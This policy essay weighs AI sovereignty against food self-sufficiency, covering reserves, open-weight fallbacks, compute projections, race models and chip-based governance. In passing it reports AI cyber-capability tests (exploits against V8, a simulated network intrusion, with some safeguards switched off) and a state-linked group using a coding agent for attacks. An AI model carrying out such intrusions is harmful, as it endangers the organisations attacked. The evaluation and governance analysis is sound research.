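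Tanner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the structure of the AI supply chain. A handful of companies dominate advanced chips and frontier models, and a failure at one of those layers affects everything above it. A country has far more room at the application layer to adapt AI to its own laws, language and industries. A government that tries to own every layer will therefore spend most of its money where it is least likely to succeed.

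The claim about adoption is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning and examples than on measurement. Song and colleagues describe how six countries, including Japan, Kenya and Brazil, combine domestic and foreign AI, but they do not measure whether countries that use foreign AI heavily do better than those that built more of their own. People who make this argument also tend to understate the risk of wide adoption. The more a country's hospitals and ministries rely on foreign AI, the more the country loses if the supply stops.

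Some of the rhetoric against self-sufficiency in AI was used earlier in food policy. Clapp points out that critics of food self-sufficiency use standard arguments that the economist Albert Hirschman identified in political debate, such as that a policy can never work or that it will achieve the opposite of its aim. Song and colleagues use both. They call technological self-sufficiency a "futile pursuit", and Blair writes that isolation and protectionism weaken sovereignty. Like the attacks on autarky that Clapp complains of, these arguments don't show that a country shouldn't produce more than it does now.

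Some of the advocates also have an interest in the outcome. Clapp quotes a senior executive at Cargill, one of the world's largest grain traders, who called the idea of self-sufficiency in every food "a nonsense". Tanner and colleagues wrote for the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, two think tanks whose donors include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft; TSMC also gives to Brookings. Their report discloses this and says donations did not influence its findings. The Tony Blair Institute has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which sells cloud services to governments. These interests don't affect the arithmetic of comparative advantage, but they are a reason for more caution about the advocates' judgements of how risky dependence is, since the donors sell what dependent countries buy.

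### If suppliers stop selling

The main objection to the case for trade is that it assumes suppliers will keep selling. In June 2026, the US ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order applied equally to allies, including Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the UK, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that Anthropic then disabled both models worldwide, so even customers the order did not cover lost access. The US lifted the restrictions after its Commerce Department reviewed the security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

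Unlike a drought, a government can choose which buyers to cut off and when. It can also stop several suppliers from selling at once. A ministry that buys models from two American companies has some protection if one goes bankrupt, but none against an order that covers both.

Given this reply, the case for trade holds only if cut-offs are rare or mild enough that the savings from trade outweigh the losses. If buying abroad saves a country €1 billion a year and a cut-off would cost it €20 billion, trade is cheaper on average as long as cut-offs happen less than once every 20 years. If wider adoption doubles the cost of a cut-off, they must happen less than once every 40 years for trade to stay cheaper. Averages can mislead for food, because later savings can't make up for a famine. Most losses of AI are easier to recover from, though losing cyber defences during a war may not be.

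A buyer can tolerate more frequent cut-offs if it can switch quickly to a supplier under a different government. Switching is realistic for everyday uses of AI, where a slightly weaker model will often do. It is much harder for the most advanced chips, where buyers have to rely mainly on the supplier's interest in selling. Chipmakers have a strong interest in selling, but the governments that can stop their exports may care more about security than sales.

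Even Song and colleagues say that countries need some domestic compute for health care and national security in case foreign access fails, although they think governments often overstate how much they need.

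## The case for reserves, several suppliers and partial capacity

A country can also accept that it will depend on foreign suppliers and prepare for one of them to stop selling. This approach, called managed interdependence, aims to limit the harm any one supplier can do. Its supporters focus on how well the country could get through a cut-off, and they treat home production as only one way to help it do so.

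For food, a simple sum gives the size of the reserve a country needs:

reserve = months of cut-off × (essential use − home production − imports that continue)

Suppose a country needs at least 80 tonnes of wheat a month, grows 40, and could still buy 20 from a second supplier if its main one stopped selling. It would be 20 tonnes short each month, so it would need 120 tonnes in store to last six months. Growing another 20 tonnes a month or finding a third supplier would also close the gap. The cheapest choice depends mainly on how long the cut-off lasts. Stored grain is a cheap way to get through one bad season, but a country that expects a ten-year embargo has to grow more food.

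Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, turn the same idea into a planning model for AI. In their model a government chooses a level of openness, *O*, from 0 (autarky) to 1 (full participation in international networks). The benefits of openness, *g* ln(1 + *kO*), grow more and more slowly, while the risk, *pO*, grows steadily. If *α* is the weight the government gives to sovereignty and *λ* is its sensitivity to risk, the benefit of a little more openness equals the added risk when

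*O* = (1 − *α*)*g* / (*λp*) − 1/*k*

With the invented values *α* = 0.5, *g* = 1, *k* = 10 and *λp* = 0.8, the best level of openness is about 0.53. If the risk doubles, the best level falls to 0.21, and autarky becomes the best choice only if the risk is more than six times its original level. This result partly reflects the assumption that the first steps towards openness bring the largest benefits. The model has no term for reserves or second suppliers, but they would lower *p*, the harm from each unit of exposure, so a well-prepared country can be more open.

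### Grain reserves

Japan set up its public rice reserve in 1995, after a cold summer in 1993 ruined the harvest and forced emergency imports. The target is about 1 million tonnes, or roughly seven weeks of consumption, which should cover a once-in-a-decade poor harvest. The government buys about 200,000 tonnes a year, stores it for around five years and then sells it, mostly as animal feed. Because it buys the rice at food prices and sells most of it at lower feed prices, it loses more on these sales than it spends on storage. The scheme costs roughly ¥50 billion a year, or about ¥400 per person.

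In 2025 the retail price of rice doubled within a year, to over ¥4,200 for a 5-kilogram bag, although there had been no disastrous harvest. The reserve's designers had not planned for this. The rules allowed releases only in a serious shortage, so the agriculture ministry had to change them first. From March it auctioned reserve rice to large distributors, and the national federation of farm cooperatives bought more than 90% of it. By the end of that month only about 0.3% of the first batch had reached the shops.

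A new minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, took over in May and sold reserve rice directly to retailers at a fixed price. Bags costing about ¥2,000 were on sale within days. The average price fell below ¥4,000 in June, partly because it included the cheap reserve rice, but by autumn it was above ¥4,200 again. By then the government had offered about 810,000 of the 910,000 tonnes it held in the spring. Japan had used most of its protection against a failed harvest to counter a rise in prices, and had learned that large reserves are of little use without a quick way to get rice to shops.

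A government can also empty its reserve too early. Malawi sold nearly all of its maize reserve in 2001, partly to repay the loan that had paid for it, and had little left when famine struck early the next year.

Switzerland avoids the problem of ageing stock by leaving storage to private companies. The law obliges importers of basic foods to hold enough for about three to four months of national consumption. They sell the oldest stock through their normal business and replace it, so little goes to waste. The state guarantees the loans that finance the stocks, and levies on the goods pay for storage. All compulsory stocks, including fuel and medicines, cost between 10 and 20 francs per resident a year.

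Countries can also share a reserve. In 2012 the ten countries then in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) set up the ASEAN Plus Three Emergency Rice Reserve with China, Japan and South Korea. Together they promised 787,000 tonnes, most of which stays in each country's own warehouses until another member asks for it. The total is about one day's rice consumption for the whole group, so it could help one country a lot after a typhoon but would do almost nothing in a region-wide shortage. Members have used the scheme mainly for donations after disasters, and much less for the advance purchase contracts it also allows.

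### Second suppliers and rules against export bans

Singapore, which imports more than 90% of its food, shows how having more than one supplier helps when one stops exporting. In June 2022 Malaysia, which supplied about a third of Singapore's chicken, banned exports to keep prices down at home. Shops in Singapore ran short of fresh chicken, but importers brought in more frozen meat from Brazil and other countries, and within a month the government had approved Indonesia as a new source. Switching suppliers worked because cooks can use chicken from one country in place of chicken from another, and because regulators had already approved farms in many countries.

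Trade rules offer importers weaker protection. The WTO generally forbids export bans, but a government may temporarily restrict food exports to prevent or relieve a "critical" shortage, and it largely decides for itself what is critical. It should also give notice and consider the effect on importers' food security, though most developing countries are exempt from this duty. In 2022 WTO members agreed not to block food that the UN's World Food Programme buys for humanitarian aid, but no rule obliges an exporter to keep selling to ordinary customers during a shortage.

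### What a country can store for AI

Stockpiling spare chips the way countries store grain would be a poor use of money. Newer chips do more work for each dollar, so a chip loses much of its value in storage. It makes more sense to use the chips and decide in advance which users will give way in an emergency. A public data centre might serve university researchers in normal times and hospitals during a cut-off. Like the Swiss stocks, such a reserve is also useful in normal times. The country would still need to store spare parts, because it could not replace anything that broke during a cut-off.

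A trained model is much easier to store than a chip. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive. The stored copy does not spoil, though it slowly goes out of date.

Running the model is harder than storing it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. It puts the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that price, the hardware for one running copy costs about $2 million to $3 million, and $100 million would pay for 30 to 50 copies, before electricity and staff. Each copy can serve many people at once, so even quite small states can afford to run the model.

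Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights of open models and keep enough inference capacity to run them. A service that hosts the same models abroad is a weaker fallback, because a foreign government can shut it down as easily as it can withdraw a closed model. Woodward and Rogoyski list four forms of sovereignty that a country can attain without training frontier models, with costs given as rough orders of magnitude.

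| Form of sovereignty | What the country pays for | Cost | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Data centres under domestic control that run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of access to foreign models |
| Data and governance | Control of the data used by AI systems, and legal power to audit them | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Foreign access to sensitive data |
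| National models | Adapting open-weight models to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by foreign companies |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent testing, and people who can run and adapt the systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use AI |

The inference row describes the closest counterpart to a grain reserve and a sensible minimum for a country that can afford little else. The last row matters because a reserve has to reach its users quickly, as Japan's rice releases illustrate. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular tests in which critical services switch from a foreign model to the domestic fallback. A hospital that has never made the switch may find that its software works with only one model.

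Britain has chosen roughly this mix. In the year after its January 2025 action plan, its public AI computing capacity rose from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second). It also has its own institute for testing models. Its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts of power, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski note that official documents don't claim Britain is trying to match the frontier.

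### How good the open-weight fallback is

A stored model is only a useful reserve if it can do the work of the model it replaces. For general tasks, the best open-weight models now come close. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

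Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on 4 November, scores higher on Raschka's index than Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that Anthropic withdrew after the June 2026 order. Had the United States never lifted the order, other countries would still have had a higher-scoring substitute in under five months.

However, index scores may overstate the ability of open-weight models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind in practice, compared with 95 days on Raschka's index. He thought it performed better on benchmarks than in real use, and that its makers had trained it partly on the output of other models. If he is right about the training, a fallback model like this could fall further behind when the makers of frontier models restrict access to them. He also warned that models now improve more in a month than they used to, so a shorter lag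 does not always mean a smaller difference in ability.

The gap is wider in cyber security. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 in two ways. The first was to have it write working attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was being able to run any code on the target. The leading models achieved this on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none. The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

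The two institutes switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. The simulated network had no defenders. Both tests measured attack, which is only indirect evidence about defence, though defenders also have to find the flaws in their own software before attackers do.

Later measurements suggest that open-weight models are still about half a year behind the frontier in cyber security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives 4 to 7 months for two slightly older models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

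Attackers can download the same open-weight models that a country would fall back on during a cut-off. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The country would therefore face attackers with models at least as good as its own, and some with better ones. For that reason Woodward and Rogoyski call trailing capability "a floor, not parity". They add that much defensive work, such as sorting through logs and reviewing code, doesn't need a frontier model.

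The supply of new open-weight models also depends on politics. In July 2026, after reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, an association of smaller technology companies wrote to the government on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. It asked for safeguards based on what a model can do and who uses it, and for continued access to models already available worldwide. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, argued the opposite case in Washington that week, according to press reports cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. By September, Mozilla reports, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

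China could also restrict its models. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the fallback would improve more slowly everywhere if Beijing stopped their publication. Neither government could delete copies that other countries already hold, although a country would need to check that the licence allows its intended use. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence. Amazon's release of Ergo on 1 December 2026 makes the fallback somewhat safer, because a country can now store strong models from both leading AI powers.

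### A chip stock frozen for two years

Stored models need chips to run on, and a cut-off could stop the supply of both models and chips. A worked example shows how well a country could manage with the chips it already has.

Suppose that in January 2026 a country had computing power equal to 150,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives the world total for that month, so the country's share was about 1%. Now suppose that it can't import any more chips for two years, and that none of its own chips break. If the world's capacity is multiplied by *G* each year, the country's share after *t* years is

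share = 1% / *G*^*t*

The table uses two estimates of *G* for total computing capacity. The average since 2022 is from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and the lower figure for the latest year is from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Li also estimates growth in the capacity to run AI agents, which rose faster because newer chips are especially good at that work. The last row assumes the country also began with 1% of this capacity.

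| What is growing | Growth per year | Share after one year | Share after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, latest year | 2.6× | 0.38% | 0.15% |
| Computing capacity, average since 2022 | 3.3× | 0.30% | 0.09% |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6× | 0.22% | 0.05% |

After two years the country has between a seventh and a twenty-first of its original share. The slower rate may be the better guide to the next two years. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and in the long run the total can't grow faster than the additions to it. Even at 2.5 times a year, the share would fall to 0.16%. The loss is similar for the largest data centres. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months,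 so a site that matched the largest one at the start would have about an eleventh of the leader's power two years later.

The country can still do more work each year with the same chips, because software improves. Only gains that need no new hardware count here. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, but part of that fall comes from better chips and from competition between sellers. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, find a 5- to 10-fold fall a year from all causes. When they look only at open models, to remove the effect of competition, and divide out the falling price of hardware, they find a gain of about threefold a year from software. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with two other estimates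 of software progress and finds that all three nearly agree.

If the amount of the same work each chip can do triples every year, the frozen stock can do 9 times as much after two years. A tax office that could check 1 million returns a day at the start could then check 9 million a day to the same standard, or about 8 million if 5% of the chips failed each year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year for software progress in training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Over two years, that range widens to between 4 and 2,500 times. The gains may also be smaller for a country with few chips, because some improvements in training help most at very large scale. If the supply of new open-weight models stopped along with the supply of chips, the country would have only the improvements its own engineers could make.

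Other countries would benefit from the same software. If the world's stock of chips multiplied by 3.3 each year and software became 3 times as good, the world would do about 10 times as much fixed work after one year and 98 times as much after two. The frozen country would do 9 times as much after two years. A compute reserve therefore protects services that have to meet a fixed standard, such as translating documents, summarising patient records or checking tax returns. It doesn't protect a country's position relative to rivals when it trains frontier models, or relative to attackers whose tools keep improving when it defends its networks.

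Even fixed-standard services could run short if people used them much more. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that worldwide demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If demand in the frozen country grew 5-fold a year, it would be 25 times as high after two years, and a reserve that met all demand at the start could then meet only 36% of it. The government would have to ration, as with food, and put hospitals ahead of entertainment chatbots.

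### Sharing compute and securing access

Small countries could split the cost of a reserve, including a large site and the scarce engineers who run it. Woodward and Rogoyski point to EuroHPC, through which European countries jointly fund supercomputers, and to a supercomputer in India funded by the United Arab Emirates that runs on American chips.

But a compute pool spreads risk less well than the shared rice reserve does, because an American order barring all foreigners from a model would hit every member on the same day. If ten countries each need 1,000 chips in an emergency, a pool of 1,000 is enough when their emergencies come one at a time, but they need 10,000 when all ten emergencies coincide. The members should agree before any cut-off on who gets priority, because the country that hosts the chips will be tempted to serve itself first.

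Having several suppliers can make a country less likely to need its reserve. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two, preferably under different governments, and an open-weight fallback. In practice the two governments are usually those of the United States and China, and many countries trust China no more than the United States. Running a Chinese model on domestic servers is safer than renting one from a Chinese company, because the data stays in the country and nobody abroad can switch the model off, but the country still has to check the model for hidden flaws. The US president gave national-security agencies similar instructions in a June 2026 memorandum, telling them to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

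A country can also ask its suppliers for guarantees. A contract can require a company to give notice before it withdraws a model and to help the country move to another, but it can't oblige the company to disobey its own government. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to negotiate published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access fails. Such an agreement would go further than the WTO's rules on food, which let exporters decide for themselves whether they face an emergency. The WTO also allows governments to restrict trade to protect their essential security interests, and a government that cut off an AI model would probably rely on that exception.

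Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that such promises can ever be fully credible, and they compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and it could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Together these systems cost tens of billions of dollars.

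## The case that national self-sufficiency drives feed an AI race

A country that builds its own AI may make itself safer but the world more dangerous. Some people fear that national AI programmes feed a race in which rivals develop AI faster and less carefully than each would choose to if the others held back. They argue that this can happen even if no government wants a race, because rivals mistake one another's protective measures for threats, and the resulting competition leads developers to cut corners. They also argue that countries that each protect themselves alone break up a trading system that serves them all, and that new chip industries make dangerous projects harder to monitor.

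### One state's protection, another's threat

The argument starts from what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with a householder, who can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. Britain depended on imports, so it needed a navy strong enough to prevent a blockade, and a navy that strong could also cut off other countries' trade. The United States supplied most of its own needs for much of its history and had little fear of invasion, so it could be secure without threatening others.

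In Jervis's account, self-sufficiency in ordinary goods can ease the security dilemma, and dependence can deepen it. Anyone who thinks self-sufficiency in AI feeds a race has to show that one country's AI threatens others, as Britain's navy did, rather than only securing its own supply, as America's farms did.

According to Jervis, the security dilemma is mild if states can tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones and if defence is easier than attack. When neither holds, even states that want only to keep what they have will arm against each other. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart, because a data centre that serves hospitals can also search a rival's networks for weaknesses, and it looks the same from outside. The evidence on whether AI favours defence is mixed. Woodward and Rogoyski expect AI to help well-funded defenders while poorer organisations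 and states fall further behind. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, reports that Washington already restricts access to American models, partly for fear that Chinese users could turn them against American infrastructure. Beijing has parallel fears and is moving towards similar controls.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that the analyst Paul Scharre doubts this amounts to an arms race and sees an ordinary security dilemma instead. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon that one can count, and that military spending on it is growing far more slowly than spending does in real arms races. The paper adds that arms races don't reliably cause wars. These are good reasons not to predict a war over AI, but developers can take dangerous shortcuts even if there is no war.

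### How competition reduces care

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show why competitors take such shortcuts. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

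A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is an extra risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

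*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

up to the maximum of 1. With *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| Number of teams | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

Enmity and the number of teams appear in the formula only multiplied together, so doubling either has the same effect on the risk. A national AI programme could therefore raise the risk by adding a competitor or by making existing competitors more hostile.

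In this example, if every team knows every other team's capability, the risk at an enmity of 1 rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five. But extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows the real values of *μ* and *e*. The model also has every team choose once, with no chance to watch a rival and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds that chance by modelling two companies, or perhaps two states, that keep advancing a dangerous technology until each decides to stop. When the danger is low compared with the profits, each carries on whatever the other does, but when it is high, each prefers to stop if the other stops too. The heads of Google DeepMind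 and Anthropic took roughly that second position in January 2026, when both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it.

Neither side goes far past the point where the danger outweighs the profit if each can immediately see when the other has stopped. But if they are slow to find out, both may race until disaster strikes, and this is the only possible outcome if they also trust each other too little.

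Openness increases the danger in the first model and mostly reduces it in the second because it reveals different facts in each. In the first, a team may learn that a rival is close behind, which gives it a reason to hurry. In the second, it may learn that a rival has stopped, so it can stop too without falling behind. A closed national AI industry makes it harder to confirm that a rival has stopped. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing itself encourages secrecy and leaves less time for research on keeping advanced AI under control.

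People in an experiment behaved somewhat as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but also a growing risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants chose it partly because of early habits, their opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not only because they liked risk. However, each participant's risk affected only that participant, whereas an AI disaster could harm people who never joined the race.

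How states can escape an AI race depends on whether racing is in each state's own interest. Many advocates of racing treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In that case, states need an enforceable agreement to slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues instead that racing is not in a state's own interest, because its benefits are smaller than they look and it makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, better information about the danger could persuade states to slow down.

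### When every country protects itself separately

A drive for self-sufficiency can also do harm through trade. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a world in which one dominant state controls something that other countries need, such as a payment system. The state can threaten to withhold access unless they make concessions, but it can't demand concessions that would hurt them more than losing access would. Its power therefore depends on how poor their alternatives are. Economies of scale make trade worthwhile, but they also make buyers dependent by leaving them with worse alternatives. A payment system, for example, is more useful the more people use it, so the largest one is far better than any national substitute.

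Each country has a reason to subsidise a domestic alternative or restrict the foreign service. A country that leaves the shared system makes it less useful to those that remain, but doesn't take their loss into account. In the simplest version of the model, all countries end up relying entirely on their own systems, and all are worse off than they would be with neither coercion nor defences against it.

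A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows how the break-up can spread. Ten countries share a service that is worth 1 point to each user for every country that uses it, so each gets 10 points. A domestic service would give a country 6. Nine countries expect to lose 3.5 points to coercion, which leaves them with 6.5, so they stay. The tenth expects to lose 5, so it leaves and gets 6 points instead of 5. The shared service is now worth only 9 points to each remaining country, or 5.5 after the expected loss from coercion, so they leave too. The tenth country has gained 1 point, and the other nine have lost 4.5 in total.

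If the dominant state could convince the tenth country that it would lose only 2.5 points to coercion, no country would leave. Clayton and colleagues likewise find that a dominant state can gain by committing to use less coercion, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives. The American order of June 2026 did the opposite, since it had no published criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies.

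Some steps towards self-sufficiency may still be worthwhile under this model. A supplier's power grows disproportionately as it approaches full control, so cutting its market share from 95% to 85% greatly reduces its power. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could gain much security with little fragmentation by finding other sources for a few key inputs. They apply the model to finance, not AI. Chips and AI models also have large economies of scale, but the losses from fragmentation may be smaller because Brazil's use of an AI model doesn't make it more useful to Kenya, as it might with a payment system.

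Fragmentation affects the risk of a race as well as prosperity. Jervis argues that states cooperate most easily when each could survive being cheated but would lose a lot if cooperation collapsed. Modest domestic capacity helps a state survive being cheated, but complete separation means it would no longer lose much from a collapse.

### Chip supply as a means of control

Self-sufficiency in chips would also reduce the concentration of supply, which worries buyers but could help governments control dangerous AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, and a large data centre full of them is hard to hide.

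Few companies can make these chips. Production still depends on TSMC and ASML. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory the chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors would have to watch fewer than 20 factories.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe how an agreement to limit dangerous training could use this. Inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a monitored data centre. Members would normally not let chips or chip-making equipment leave the scheme. Any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production.

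Older chips are harder to control. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI knows which data centres hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It can trace most of the other chips to an owner, but hundreds of thousands or more remain untraced. Inspectors would therefore rely heavily on monitoring new production, which is the part of the scheme that a separate supply chain would weaken most.

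A domestic chip supply chain would also make it harder to persuade a country to join an international AI agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would withhold the most advanced chips from non-members. A state with equally good chips of its own could ignore that threat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises the concern that a country might join an agreement, build up a chip industry as a member and then withdraw.

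Governments that restrict chip exports can weaken their own leverage. Sastry and colleagues warn that restricting China's access to chips gives it more reason to build a supply chain without American involvement. Doing so would be extremely difficult, but if China succeeded, the United States would have less power to limit Chinese AI by withholding chips.

Not all self-sufficiency has this effect. Building a national data centre full of Nvidia chips doesn't make the chip supply any less concentrated. Europe's planned foundry would give inspectors one more factory to check, and would weaken an agreement only if Europe refused inspection or later left the agreement.

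Under this argument, dependent countries would also have to remain exposed to a cut-off now so that governments could one day enforce an agreement that does not yet exist. That is a lot to ask, but it would be easier to accept if the supplier states promised reliable access in return.

### No level that counts as enough

These arguments apply poorly to food. A population needs only so much grain, so a government with full granaries has little reason to store more. One country's grain reserves rarely alarm its neighbours, because stored grain can't be used to attack them and doesn't make their own food less nourishing.

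AI has military uses, and much of its value depends on what rivals have. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare it to combat aircraft, noting that a small fifth-generation fleet would do well against a larger second-generation one. They propose measuring AI sovereignty as the share of a country's AI that comes from its own sources, and measuring AI power separately, by the country's total computing capacity and number of frontier models, especially those of the newest generation. Sovereignty cannot exceed 100%, like a food self-sufficiency ratio that leaves out exports, but power has no upper limit, so a country could be fully sovereign and still feel weak.

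Clancy and Naugle suggest that arms races may follow if governments start to base decisions on their power relative to adversaries. Their model is qualitative and they haven't tested it on data, but their point about relative power is sound. A government that aims to run its essential services at home can reach that goal, while one that aims to match the leader has to keep spending for as long as the leader does.

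Frontier training has no natural stopping point, because a model is no longer at the frontier once rivals release a better one, even if it is still useful.

Inference capacity is more like grain, but only for some uses. A tax office needs enough computing to check its returns, and more would add little, but in cyber conflict extra capacity always has a use. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and that the attackers used a commercial model rather than their own. A country can therefore mount such an attack without training a frontier model.

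A shortage of skilled labour used to limit the number of cyber attacks, and AI is removing that limit. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that a full attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65, so £1 million would pay for about 15,000 attempts. No public model had completed the whole attack by then, but tests that July showed that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, can sometimes finish one. Defenders can also use extra computing capacity to look for flaws in their own systems, so each side has a reason to match the other's capacity.

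How a country uses its computing power therefore matters more than whether it trains models or only runs them. A government that wants a reserve for hospitals can reassure its neighbours by matching the size of the reserve to the services it protects and letting outsiders inspect it. Sastry and colleagues also discuss physical limits on the connections between chips, which would cap how much computing power a single project could combine. The cap would have to allow for the 64 linked chips that Kimi K3 needs, but could still rule out a frontier training run. It would not stop the country from using the reserve for cyber attacks, so rivals would still need some way to check its use.

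### The case for more AI powers

The opposing case begins with Yoshua Bengio's concern that one country could use AI to dominate the rest. If a single government controlled the AI that other countries need for defence, it could dictate terms to them, and its mistakes would affect everyone. If other countries had strong AI of their own, they could resist together.

Advocates of controlling chips also take this danger seriously. Sastry and colleagues, including Bengio, warn that central control over computing power could help governments suppress dissent and entrench inequality, and could lead them to make worse economic decisions.

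However, spreading AI development across more countries is also dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which many actors can each take a dangerous step alone, so the least cautious one decides what happens. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking. Several of the developers dismissed safety concerns. Suppose each country able to train a dangerous model has a 2% chance a year of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The yearly risk is then about 4% with two such countries and about 18% with ten.

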